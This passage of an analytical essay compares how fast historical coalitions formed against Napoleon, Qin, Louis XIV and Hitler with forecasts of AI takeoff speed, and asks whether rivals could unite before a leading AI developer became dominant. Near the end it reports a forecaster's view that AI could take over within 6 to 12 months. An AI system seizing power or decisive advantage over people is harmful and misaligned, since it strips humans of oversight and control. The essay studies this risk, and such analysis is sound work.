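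The allies could write the treaty so quickly because they had an old one to copy. In the Treaty of Chaumont, signed a year earlier, the same four powers had promised to keep 150,000 men each in the field against Napoleon and to stay allied for 20 years. The new treaty reaffirmed Chaumont and recreated the earlier alliance, according to FutureLearn. The four powers had also fought Napoleon for most of the previous two decades, so they already agreed that he was dangerous.

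The allies did not have to trust each other much. Less than three months earlier, on 3 January, Austria and Britain had signed a secret treaty with France against Prussia and Russia because of disputes over Poland and Saxony. Napoleon's return made these disputes less important, and the negotiators settled what remained while the armies marched.

Even so, the allies were far from ready. Britain's standing army was smaller than the force it had promised, as Lumen Learning's *Napoleon’s Defeat at Waterloo* notes, and it paid its allies to make up part of the difference. Politics at home also moved more slowly than diplomacy in Vienna. According to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, one speaker complained on 22 May that members were expected to give their opinion a day after receiving the relevant papers. Almost two months after the allies signed the treaty, he still did not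 know how the other governments had received a declaration Britain had attached to it.

The armies also took time to arrive. World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of Waterloo* lists the five that the coalition planned to use:

| Army | Planned position | Planned size |
|---|---|---|
| British, Dutch and German, under Wellington | Belgium | 105,000 |
| Prussian, under Blücher | Belgium | 120,000 |
| Austrian | Upper Rhine | 200,000 |
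| Russian | Middle Rhine | 150,000 |
| Austrian and Italian | Farther south | 75,000 |

That makes 650,000 men, but only the first two armies, about a third of the total, were in position to fight in June. Napoleon had around 125,000 men available for a campaign in Belgium, where he again tried to defeat his enemies one by one, this time within days. He was outnumbered there as well, but he could hope to beat the two armies separately before the Austrians and Russians arrived.

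Napoleon's army began to cross the River Sambre into Belgium on 15 June. On 16 June he defeated Blücher's Prussians at Ligny and believed he had driven them away from Wellington, but they had retreated in a direction that kept them close to him. When Napoleon attacked Wellington at Waterloo on 18 June, the Prussians arrived that afternoon and helped destroy the French army. Napoleon abdicated again on 22 June, and the fighting around Paris stopped in early July. Waterloo came 109 days after his landing in France and 85 days after the treaty.

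This is the best example of a coalition that formed in time, and it gives some idea of how fast governments and armies of that period could move. But circumstances helped a great deal. The allies had gathered in one city, and they had a treaty to copy, recent experience of fighting together, and two armies already close to the French border. If Napoleon had waited until the congress was over, their leaders would have been back in their capitals, and a letter from Vienna to London would have taken a week or more. The allies were also reviving a coalition, which is easier than creating one. More than 20 years of war with France had passed before all four powers fought it together.

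### How often alliance talks fail

We can't tell from famous coalitions how often governments tried to form one and failed. Paul Poast, a political scientist, searched diplomatic histories for negotiations that ended without a treaty and added them to a list of known alliances. He found 308 alliance negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European state. Of these, 127 (41 percent) ended without an agreement.

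The great powers did worse than that. Russia, Germany, France, Austria and Britain each reached agreement in only 41 to 54 percent of their negotiations, while smaller countries such as Serbia, Poland, Greece and Bulgaria succeeded considerably more often. This is a problem for balancing coalitions because they need the great powers most.

Poast's later book, *Arguing About Alliances*, uses a narrower sample, limited to talks about fighting together, in attack or defense, with at most five participants (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues 2021, *Roundtable XII-7*). About half of these talks failed. Poast argues that talks usually succeed when the participants already agree on whom they would fight and how. When they disagree, success depends on whether they have attractive alternatives, such as another ally or staying out of the war. By this standard, the allies of 1815 were in an unusually good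 position, since they had the same enemy and had already beaten him with a common plan.

A coalition often needs several agreements. If it needs three, and each independently has a 59 percent chance of success, the average in the larger sample, all three succeed only about one time in five. In practice they would not be fully independent, because a frightening enemy can make every negotiation easier at once, and one refusal can make the other agreements pointless. Still, the calculation is a reason to expect that a coalition of many members will take more than one attempt.

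Governments can improve their chances of reaching an alliance agreement by also offering something else. Poast estimates that an offer of trade cooperation raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points between 1860 and 1945. The effect fell to at most 23 points when he allowed for offers that historians may have failed to record in talks that collapsed. Either figure could be far off, because he found only 12 trade offers in 308 negotiations.

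These numbers cover only whether talks succeeded, so we have to look at individual cases to see how long they took. Britain and Germany negotiated on and off for much of 1901 and failed. Talks on the North Atlantic Treaty began in Washington in July 1948, and the members signed it nine months later, in April 1949. The quickest example comes from the Second World War. British and American leaders met in Washington on 22 December 1941, and ten days later the first governments signed the Declaration by United Nations, which committed 26 governments to fight the Axis together. By then most of those governments were already at war, and British and American officers had secretly worked out a joint strategy earlier in 1941.

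Signed alliances do not always last. Tongfi Kim, a contributor to the roundtable, notes that Bulgaria and Serbia formed an alliance in early 1912 and were fighting each other by the summer of 1913. Saxony and Hanover signed a defense pact with Prussia in May 1849 and left it in October. Brett Ashley Leeds, another contributor, and her colleagues found in earlier research that allies failed to meet their obligations about a quarter of the time. Combined with the 41 percent of talks that fail, this gives an average negotiation about a 44 percent chance of producing an alliance that its members honor. That estimate is rough because the two figures come from different samples.

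The 44 percent figure also leaves out governments that never started to negotiate. Fuhrmann and colleagues point out that Poast's book explains only what happens once talks begin. If the six Chinese states that Qin conquered never approached each other, for example, they would not count as failed negotiations. The chance that threatened states will form a reliable alliance must therefore be lower than 44 percent, perhaps much lower.

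### How much the five cases can tell us

Five conquerors are a very small sample, chosen because they became famous for conquest. If a coalition forms so early that the would-be conqueror gives up, there are no victims and no intervals to measure. A list of conquerors therefore makes coalitions look slower than they are. The Chinese record includes some successful coalitions that such a list would miss. Qi Haixia describes how other states attacked Wei in 353 BC and again in 342 BC to rescue the neighbors it was besieging. Few people outside China have heard of Wei, partly because these coalitions worked. Qi Haixia also describes how five states, including Qin, nearly destroyed the state of Qi in 284 BC.

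Four of the five conquerors were also European. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, complain that almost everything scholars think they know about the balance of power comes from modern Europe and the recent past. They collected eight studies of other times and places, from ancient Assyria to the Americas before and after Columbus, and concluded that much of the conventional wisdom does not fit these cases. European coalitions eventually stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler, but we should not assume that coalitions usually succeed in the end.

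The times in the table also depend heavily on when we start counting. Britain's guarantee to Poland came 16 days after the occupation of Prague but more than a year after the occupation of Austria. If we think the other powers should have been alarmed in March 1936, when German troops marched into the demilitarized Rhineland, the guarantee took three years. No single figure is the right one, because governments became alarmed at different times.

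The intervals are also uncertain because the conquerors partly chose them. Louis XIV used the years before 1672 to buy off England and Sweden. Bismarck passed up a chance to fight France over Luxembourg in 1867. Qi Haixia argues that Qin avoided annexing any large state for generations, and took only cities and border territory, because the other states considered destroying a major power unacceptable. Qin was already far stronger than each of them when it started to conquer them outright.

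A long interval between victims may mean that the conqueror was waiting for its rivals to relax, and could have moved faster if it hadn't minded alarming them. Sometimes the delay had a simpler cause. Hitler wanted to attack in the west in November 1939, soon after defeating Poland, but he kept postponing the attack until the following May, often because of bad weather.

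## Why past coalitions came late: ignorance or unwillingness

A conqueror that moves twice as fast leaves its rivals half as long to unite, but the lost time matters only if they would have used it. More time may help rivals who have not yet noticed the danger, but it may not help those who know about it and would rather take a bribe or let somebody else fight. Scholars disagree about whether ignorance or unwillingness mattered more in the past, and the same government often had several reasons to wait.

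### Why Qin's neighbors did not unite in time

States in ancient China and early modern Europe fought constantly and often allied against whichever became too strong, but only the Chinese states ended up under a single ruler. Hui argues in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* that a conqueror can also work against such alliances, and that Qin did this far better than anyone in Europe.

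Qin's strength is part of the explanation. From 356 BC it replaced nobles with officials of proven ability, extended its administration down to individual households, taxed almost everything above subsistence and introduced universal conscription. Before these reforms, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power, or 7 percent. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, or 54 percent, and won 47 of the wars it started. Other states responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the three that beat it did too little damage to stop its rise.

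For a long time Qin's neighbors had some excuse for not uniting against it. Its reforms mostly improved on what other states had already tried, and until about 288 BC the state of Qi was stronger. Hui thinks Qin became the unmistakable threat only after a coalition had crushed Qi in 284 BC. By then Qin had also destroyed the best troops of Han and Wei, so when the others recognized the main danger, several of them could no longer do much about it.

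Ignorance does not explain what Zhao did next, however. In 279 BC Qin was preparing to invade Chu and asked Zhao for peace to avoid fighting on two fronts. Zhao had a strong army with a new cavalry force, which it had been using to conquer weaker neighbors. It agreed, and Qin took the western half of Chu. Qin attacked Zhao in 262 BC, so Zhao had 17 years to look for allies against an obvious threat.

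The six states also kept fighting each other, in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often attacked a state that was already fighting a neighbor.

Qin caused some of this disunity through false promises and bribery. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about 0.3 miles) if he would break his alliance with the state of Qi. He broke it, but Qin gave him only 6 *li*. The furious king attacked Qin twice and lost both times, and Qi did not intervene. In 247 BC an alliance under a general from Wei drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials at Wei's court to spread a rumor that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance broke up.

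The states that Qin conquered had mostly wasted the previous century, but time seems to have mattered most at the end. In 236 BC the strategist Li Si advised the king of Qin to conquer them quickly, because a few more years might let them recover and form another alliance. Qin followed this advice and kept handing out bribes as its armies advanced.

European conquerors were less efficient. From the end of the fifteenth century, the kings of France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries and paid for their wars by borrowing heavily and selling public offices. Their soldiers often mutinied when the money ran out. These rulers could win battles but could rarely hold and use what they conquered, so their neighbors had more time to respond.

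Revolutionary France abolished much of this system, and Hui thinks that by 1810 Napoleon was close to repeating what Qin had done. But he still relied on allies who could change sides, and they provided about half of the 600,000 men he took into Russia in 1812. Qin had raised an army of the same size against Chu entirely from its own people, although France may have had a larger population than all the Chinese states combined. Qin also killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that the states it defeated could not recover. Napoleon wanted the states he had beaten to fight for him, which left Prussia and Austria able to rebuild their armies and turn against him.

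Ancient China and modern Europe differed in many ways, and we can't tell how much each difference mattered by comparing only these two cases. But Hui's account suggests that Qin's neighbors were ignorant of the danger until about 284 BC and unwilling to unite even after they recognized it. The long delay before Qin became the obvious threat also weakened them considerably.

### Whether European states chose not to fight Napoleon

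Europeans recognized Napoleon as a danger much sooner, and it is less clear why they took so long to defeat him. Rosecrance and Lo (1996) argue in *Balancing, Stability, and War* that he threatened other states as much as the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. Yet states balanced against the Soviet Union and did not balance against Napoleon until 1813. Their explanation is that Napoleon rewarded states that stayed out of British-led coalitions and punished those that joined. Each victory made his threats more believable, so staying out and accepting a reward became a tolerable choice.

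But Austria, Russia and Prussia had all fought Napoleon before 1813. Whiteneck's reply, *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing* (2001), starts in 1792, when the wars with revolutionary France began, and lists ten occasions on which a state left a British-led coalition. Seven followed a defeat, an invasion or an occupation, and an eighth followed the threat of an invasion. In the other two cases, Prussia left over a dispute about Polish territory, and Russia left under an erratic new tsar who disliked Britain. Whiteneck concludes that most of these states stopped fighting because France had beaten them, not because Napoleon had bought them off.

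He also thinks their choices depended more on Britain than on France, and uses a simple game to explain why. The numbers below rank the outcomes for a continental state that France is threatening, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| The state's choice | Britain does little | Britain sends money and forces |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 2 | 1 |
| Join the coalition | 1 | 4 |

France does best by threatening a state whether Britain does little or commits itself. The threatened state stays out of the coalition in the first case and joins in the second. Britain committed more over time. It paid its allies £9.5 million between 1793 and 1802 and £23.25 million over the next ten years, and from 1808 it kept an army on the continent.

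The game illustrates Whiteneck's view but does not test it, because he chose the rankings himself. Joining Britain ended in disaster for Austria in 1800, 1805 and 1809, which does not look like the best available outcome. He also writes that Prussia declared war on France in 1809, but Prussia stayed out.

That mistake matters because Prussia is the best example for the other side. By Whiteneck's own count, it was at war with France for only eight years between 1792 and 1815, compared with 22 for Britain. After Austerlitz, it accepted Hanover, which belonged to the British king, in a treaty with Napoleon. Prussia, at least, seems to have behaved much as Rosecrance and Lo describe.

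For the others, Whiteneck's evidence points to an inability to fight rather than ignorance or unwillingness. The continental powers knew that Napoleon was dangerous and were often willing to resist him, but one was usually rebuilding its army while another was fighting. Austria had been at war for most of a decade by 1802, and Russia was still recovering from Friedland when Austria fought again in 1809.

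### What Britain and France doubted in 1938

Buck-passing is probably the best-known explanation for the slow response to Hitler. Christensen and Snyder attribute it to a mistaken belief that defenders had the advantage. They contrast the 1930s with 1914, when most European governments thought attackers had the advantage. Those governments feared that an ally fighting alone might be beaten within weeks, so each felt it had to follow its allies into war immediately.

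Another common explanation is that nobody knew how far Hitler's aims went. He might have wanted only to undo the peace settlement of 1919 and bring German-speaking areas into Germany. Savic and Shirkey think doubts about German strength did more harm. A government that knows its opponent's strength can plan a suitable response, even if it is unsure whether it will need one. Without that knowledge, it cannot tell how many troops or allies would be enough.

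British and French estimates of German military strength in 1938 were badly wrong. The French military thought that Germany had 116 divisions available and was building 1,000 aircraft a month, when it had 72 divisions and could build 450 aircraft a month. Each government also tended to compare Germany's forces with its own rather than with the combined forces of Britain, France and Czechoslovakia. Several German generals were much less confident in Germany's strength, and warned Hitler that his plan to invade Czechoslovakia would leave ten divisions in the west to face 56 French ones.

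Events that September let us compare the two explanations. Early in the month, Czechoslovakia offered the leader of its German minority everything he had demanded, and the Germans responded by demanding more. By then, it was clear that Hitler wanted the territory itself. If doubts about his aims had been holding France back, it should have become firmer. Instead, less than two weeks later, it joined Britain in pressing Czechoslovakia to give up the Sudetenland.

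The events of March 1939 are harder to fit into this account. When Hitler occupied Prague, he took land where most people were not German. Britain promised to defend Poland soon afterwards, even though Germany's overall military advantage over Britain had grown since the previous autumn. This suggests that British leaders had been unsure of Hitler's aims until he took Prague. But Savic and Shirkey point out that Britain had also closed much of the gap in air power, which worried its leaders most. The evidence about Hitler's aims and the balance in the air changed at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

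Better information might not have been enough in 1938. The British government did not think the Sudetenland was worth a war. Édouard Daladier, the French prime minister, told the British that "the military situation was really determined by the political situation". Leaders who had already decided not to fight may have found the gloomy estimates convenient. Savic and Shirkey accept that this is debatable.

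Both governments were also counting on delay to help them. The French cabinet thought it needed at least 18 months of rearmament to catch up in the air. Savic and Shirkey describe this as passing the buck to the future, since neither country expected the other to stop Germany on its own. They were gambling that Germany would not gain more from the delay than they did.

Other countries waited to see what everyone else would do. Poland's foreign minister promised to fight if France did, but he expected France to back down and planned to use the crisis to take the Czechoslovak district of Teschen. The Soviet Union mobilized more than 40 divisions but kept this secret until late September. It offered Czechoslovakia unconditional help only on 3 October, after German troops had occupied the border defenses.

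Poland's behavior also fits a wider pattern. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of three periods that each had three great powers, argues that when one power suddenly weakens, the other two have a strong incentive to race to take what they can from it. A quick victory may then lead other states to seize some of the victim's land rather than ally against the victor.

### When a strong ruler should attack at once

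Most of these explanations concern the victims, but the time they have also depends on what the conqueror gains by waiting. *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) models conquest as a game between rulers who can attack their neighbors. The winner of each war takes everything the loser had, including its borders, so it can then reach new neighbors. One common formula for the chance of winning, also used by Polborn and Polborn, gives the larger side a greater advantage when α is higher.

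If α is above 1, a ruler does better to attack two rivals in turn than to let them fight and then face the winner. With α = 2 and the same powers of 3, 4 and 5 as before, the leader has a 59 percent chance of defeating first the weakest and then the middle party. If it waits until one has absorbed the other, it faces a single opponent with a power of 7 and has only a 34 percent chance. It should also begin with the weakest, because starting with the middle party would lower its chance to 55 percent.

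The weakest party should attack too. It has about a 24 percent chance of winning if it fights the middle party and then the leader, but a 10 percent chance if it waits for those two to fight and then faces the survivor. Dziubiński and colleagues prove that when there are at least three rulers and α is above 1, every ruler attacks at the first opportunity. They attack because they understand the danger, and the wars end only when a single ruler is left.

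When α is below 1, the result reverses. With α = 0.5, the leader has a 46 percent chance if it waits and 33 percent if it attacks its rivals in turn. Since everyone prefers to wait, peace can last, especially if the rulers are about equally strong.

In the basic version, one ruler can attack all the others in a row before anyone else acts. Dziubiński and colleagues also tried a version in which a new ruler may get to move after every war, which gives rivals a pause between conquests. In all the examples with α above 1, the wars still continued until one ruler remained. In the examples that compare the two versions, the richest ruler did even better with the pauses. The rivals used their turns to attack each other, much as Qin's neighbors did.

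But rulers could not form alliances in that version. If they can pool their forces to defend each other, and the larger side almost always wins, a ruler attacks only with more than half of all the power. This threshold, the same as in Polborn and Polborn's model, makes conquest much harder.

The threshold is lower if some rivals cannot reach each other. Suppose seven states sit in a row, and the middle one has 4 units of power while the others have 1 each. The other six have more power in total, but only neighbors can form an alliance, so the three states on each side have only 3 units against the middle state's 4. With 40 percent of the total power, the middle state can defeat one side, absorb its power, and then defeat the other. A conqueror that can keep its enemies apart, through geography or diplomacy, may therefore need much less power than they have together.

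Destruction also limits conquest. If each war destroys more than half of what the two sides own, no state gains by attacking. If war destroys somewhat less, a strong state may leave very weak neighbors alone, because it would lose more in the war than it would gain from them. These weak states can act as buffers that keep stronger ones from fighting.

The model leaves out bribery, mistakes and the time it takes to raise an army. Dziubiński and colleagues also could not find clear evidence on how much size matters in real wars, though Clausewitz thought that an army twice the size of its opponent almost never lost. If he was right, α is well above 1 and strong rulers usually have good reason to hurry, unless hurrying would push their rivals into an alliance.

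### How often states unite against the strongest

Single cases can support almost any view of coalitions, so we also need broader evidence. Levy and Thompson (2002) complained in *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000* that hardly anyone had systematically tested whether states balance against a dominant power.

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, reported on eight studies from outside modern Europe that Kaufman and colleagues had collected, including work on the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, and East Asia up to 1900. For each, they asked whether states resisted the strongest power and whether several great powers survived or one came to dominate. They found no general tendency toward balance, and one power often came to dominate.

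This evidence seriously weakens the case for expecting a coalition to form sooner or later. But it is weaker evidence about why rivals fail to stop a conqueror, because the cause may be ignorance, unwillingness or weakness. It is also not independent of the evidence on Qin, since Hui wrote the study of China.

Levy and Thompson (2010) found in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* that, over the past five centuries, European states frequently united against a dominant land power but did so much less often against the leading sea power, such as Britain in the nineteenth century. When the leading sea power was especially strong, coalitions against it became rarer and smaller, and states were more likely to ally with it than against it.

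Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers mostly want access to markets, while a strong land power may want its neighbors' territory. Whiteneck makes a similar point about Britain, which offered its allies trade and money and did not threaten their borders. In these cases, other states stayed out of a coalition because they had judged, often correctly, that the strongest power did not threaten them, rather than because they had failed to see a danger.

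An AI company or state that sells access to its models and claims no territory might look more like a sea power than like Napoleon. Other countries could then have good reasons to work with it for years. But Britain's navy could not have conquered France or Russia, however large it grew. If an AI leader could turn commercial strength into a decisive strategic advantage, the habit of tolerating sea powers would be a poor guide for its rivals.

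### What shorter intervals would change

The faster the leader's strength grows, the harder it is to judge, because information goes out of date sooner. If the leader doubles its power every five years, an estimate that was accurate a year ago is now 13 percent too low. If it doubles every six months, the same estimate is 75 percent too low. Britain and France misjudged Germany badly even though its army and air force changed slowly enough for spies and attachés to count them.

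Defeated or unprepared states would also have less time to recover or rearm. Prussia had more than six years between Jena and its next war against Napoleon, and used some of them to reform its army. A conqueror that returned after six months would find its victims still weak. The French plan to catch up after 18 months of rearmament would have been useless against an enemy ready to attack in six months.

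A longer interval helps states much less when they are exploiting each other's weakness. Zhao had 17 years and Qin's neighbors as a group had several decades, but they spent much of that time on their own wars. More time also gives the conqueror more chances to bribe officials and break up alliances. It doesn't solve the problem in the 3-4-5 example either, because the weakest party fears what its partner will do after they have won, and waiting doesn't make that fear less reasonable.

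Speed could even make some rivals more willing to act. If Christensen and Snyder are right, governments that expect an ally to fall within weeks may rush to its defense, as they did in 1914. They would still need forces that could arrive in time.

Fast conquest should also make it less attractive for a state to sell its neutrality. Suppose each year of neutrality earns a state 2 percent of everything it stands to lose. A state that expects to be attacked in 20 years would collect 40 percent first, which may be worth having, but one that expects to be attacked in a year would collect only 2 percent. A fast conqueror therefore has to pay much more for neutrality, but only if the states it approaches already know that they are next.

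## How fast AI could move, set against the historical intervals

Past coalitions took weeks or months to make their first promises, and usually years to assemble an army that could win. Whether AI rivals would have enough time to unite depends partly on how far a leading developer could get in the same period. Forecasters often measure such progress by how many years it would have taken at the recent pace.

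### Forecasts of takeoff speed

Many forecasts borrow a model from the economics of growth. If AI can do AI research as well as people can, then a project's research labor equals its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software, as Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If the software becomes twice as efficient, the project can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done, partly because they duplicate each other's work, and good ideas get harder to find.

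Suppose doubling the workforce raises its output by 50 percent. If each doubling of efficiency takes 40 percent more work than the last, it takes 7 percent less time, so progress accelerates. If each takes 60 percent more work, it takes 7 percent longer, so progress slows. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on small differences in quantities that nobody can measure very precisely.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a model of this kind in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by Forethought. Its forerunner was Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which centered on computing power. They start when AI can do all AI research, and ask how far AI could then advance through better software alone. Their simulation draws random values for three uncertain quantities: the initial speedup, how quickly returns diminish, and how far software can improve before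 it reaches a limit. They give about a 60 percent chance that the feedback loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

The estimate of the limit on software is especially speculative. It came from asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain, and having others review the answers. The person who did the interviews later agreed, in a discussion of the paper, that the range should have been much wider, which would make dramatic explosions more likely.

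The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, expects full automation of AI research soon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe how their model predicts the first big step, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their preferred method starts from how much AI speeds up those engineers today. If they work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra speed is 0.5. The forecasters estimate how long this extra speed takes to double, then extend the trend until it reaches the level they expect from full automation of coding.

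In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress down. They use the term for an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029.

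In the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities forecast in the scenario had moved at about 65 percent of the expected pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. That is a fairly good record for such an aggressive scenario. Still, a forecast that moves by a year or more between August and November could easily move again.

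Ord doubts the most extreme models, in which capability becomes infinite on a particular date. In Bostrom's formula, that date is 18 months after the crossover. Ord shows that capability can't become infinite this way if every trip around the feedback loop takes some minimum time, because an AI has to finish an improvement before the improved AI can help with the next one. He calls the time each trip takes the generation time. It might be seconds for rewriting the software around a model, months for redesigning pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), and decades for inventing a new way to make chips.

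Suppose we add a generation time to Bostrom's example, so that each round of improvement takes three months and the leader uses its latest finished AI for the next round. At month 18, when the original formula gives infinite capability, the leader has only 6 times the capability it had at the crossover. But it has 26 times that capability at month 24 and 106 times at month 27, when it is almost ten times as capable as a follower six months behind. The leader still overtakes five such followers combined, but it does so by month 27 instead of after about 16 months, which gives rivals most of another year.

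Ord thinks that in a plausible explosion, the growth rate would climb from human speed to machine speed, stay high for a while, and then fall as the AI approached some limit. He also warns that AI could be dangerous without an explosion in the mathematical sense. If AI only made research ten times faster, we would still get a decade of progress every year.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the claim of explosive growth is extraordinary and needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas get harder to find. For example, keeping up the usual doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Any slow part of the process can also hold up the rest. And in fields such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains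 in performance.

The first and last of these points are weaker than they look. An 18-fold increase in researchers over roughly 20 doublings is about 15 percent more per doubling, and a workforce that itself doubled each time could supply that. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, and Ord points out that the same progress looks exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent.

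The argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If AI does half of the research instantly and the other half takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only twice as fast. For a tenfold speedup, AI would have to do 90 percent of the work. Still, Thorstad is arguing against growth that continues until AI is far beyond human ability, and rivals could run out of time to unite well before that.

### How much AI speeds up research today

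METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look outsiders have had at this question. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate from these estimates that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level *AI 2027* forecast for five months later.

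The estimate is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and that including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check how METR reached its main conclusions.

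METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But it is far from certain that the acceleration will compound. Ord shows that we cannot tell from a period of faster growth alone whether an explosion will follow, because that depends on how returns behave at capability levels nobody has reached yet.

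The report has nevertheless changed minds. In 2019, Kokotajlo argued against Christiano's picture of gradual progress. Christiano now expects very rapid progress and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz adds that many skeptics remain.

The numbers from OpenAI are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

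| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. But they are much better at some kinds of work than others. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, and only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

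Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that influential forecasts are far too aggressive. An extrapolation from benchmark scores suggested that by September the best models would have an 80 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. By Naam's calculation, this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

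This is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do reliably on its own. It is weaker evidence of how much AI speeds up researchers who check its work, since an agent that fails half the time can still save them hours. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of changes. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true if AI's help only kept progress on its usual trend, or if its effect grew during the autumn. The current speedup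 thus seems to lie between none and about threefold, and probably differs between companies.

### When a coalition would be too slow

Suppose a leader can dominate everyone else once it has made three more years of progress at today's pace. If it speeds up to *s* times today's pace, it needs 3/*s* years, and a coalition that takes longer than that is too late. The coalition therefore fails when

s > years of progress needed for dominance / response time in years

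The first alliance against Louis XIV took eight months to form, which would be too slow if AI progress ran at more than 4.5 times today's pace. Britain promised to defend Poland after 16 days, which would be too slow only above about 68 times today's pace. The next table shows how these limits change if dominance takes one or ten years of progress at today's pace. Each number is the multiple of today's pace above which the response comes too late.

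| Response | One year of progress | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 days (promise to Poland, 1939) | 23 | 68 | 228 |
| 109 days (Napoleon's landing to Waterloo, 1815) | 3.3 | 10 | 33 |
| 8 months (alliance against Louis XIV, 1668) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 15 |
| 2 years 9 months (a force able to stop Germany, 1941) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.6 |

The first row is much too encouraging, because Britain's promise did not save Poland. If rivals need as long as the coalition against Hitler did to assemble a force that can stop the leader, they will be too late if AI progress is just 10 percent faster than today. If dominance takes only one year of progress, they will be too late even at today's pace.

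"Today's pace" could also mean the pace before AI contributed much to research. In that case, METR's estimate already puts Anthropic at about 2 times that pace, above the limit of 1.1. Anthropic would pass 4.5 if it sped up by a further factor of 2.25.

Davidson and Houlden's estimates imply that, once AI can do all AI research, a leader has a 20 to 60 percent chance of making three years of progress in less than eight months. Rivals that take eight months to respond might therefore be too late. By the bottleneck arithmetic, a 4.5-fold speedup requires AI to take over at least 78 percent of the research, and a 68-fold speedup requires more than 98 percent.

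Most of the inputs are guesses. Only the response times come from historical events, and those depend on when we start counting. The three-year figure is an assumption, roughly at the top of the range of leads that Kokotajlo thought would probably be decisive. Nobody knows how much progress would let a leader dominate its rivals, or whether any amount would be enough against nuclear powers. If dominance took 30 years of progress at today's pace, rivals who responded within eight months would still be in time even if AI moved at up to 45 times that pace.

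The calculation also assumes that the leader's speed stays constant. Suppose instead that its speed starts at twice today's pace and doubles every six months. The leader then makes three years of progress in just under ten months, instead of 18 at a constant speed. If its speed doubles every three months, it needs about seven months, and an eight-month response comes too late. Acceleration also makes a late start more damaging. With the six-month doubling, rivals who only become alarmed after six months have less than four left.

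### How far behind the rivals are

Rivals with their own AI would advance too. If dominance requires a lead equal to three years of progress at today's pace, a rival that always stays three months behind is safe until both advance at 12 times today's pace, or six times if the rival stays six months behind.

The leading American AI companies are close in capability. In mid-November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newest model second, behind one that Anthropic had also released that month. These are public models, and the gap between the companies' internal models may be different.

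Most countries have no developer near the frontier, so in an emergency they might have to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these come from China and are some months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, led the open-weight models on an independent index in early December. A coalition that relied on such models would have fairly capable AI, but it would depend on their developers to keep publishing new ones.

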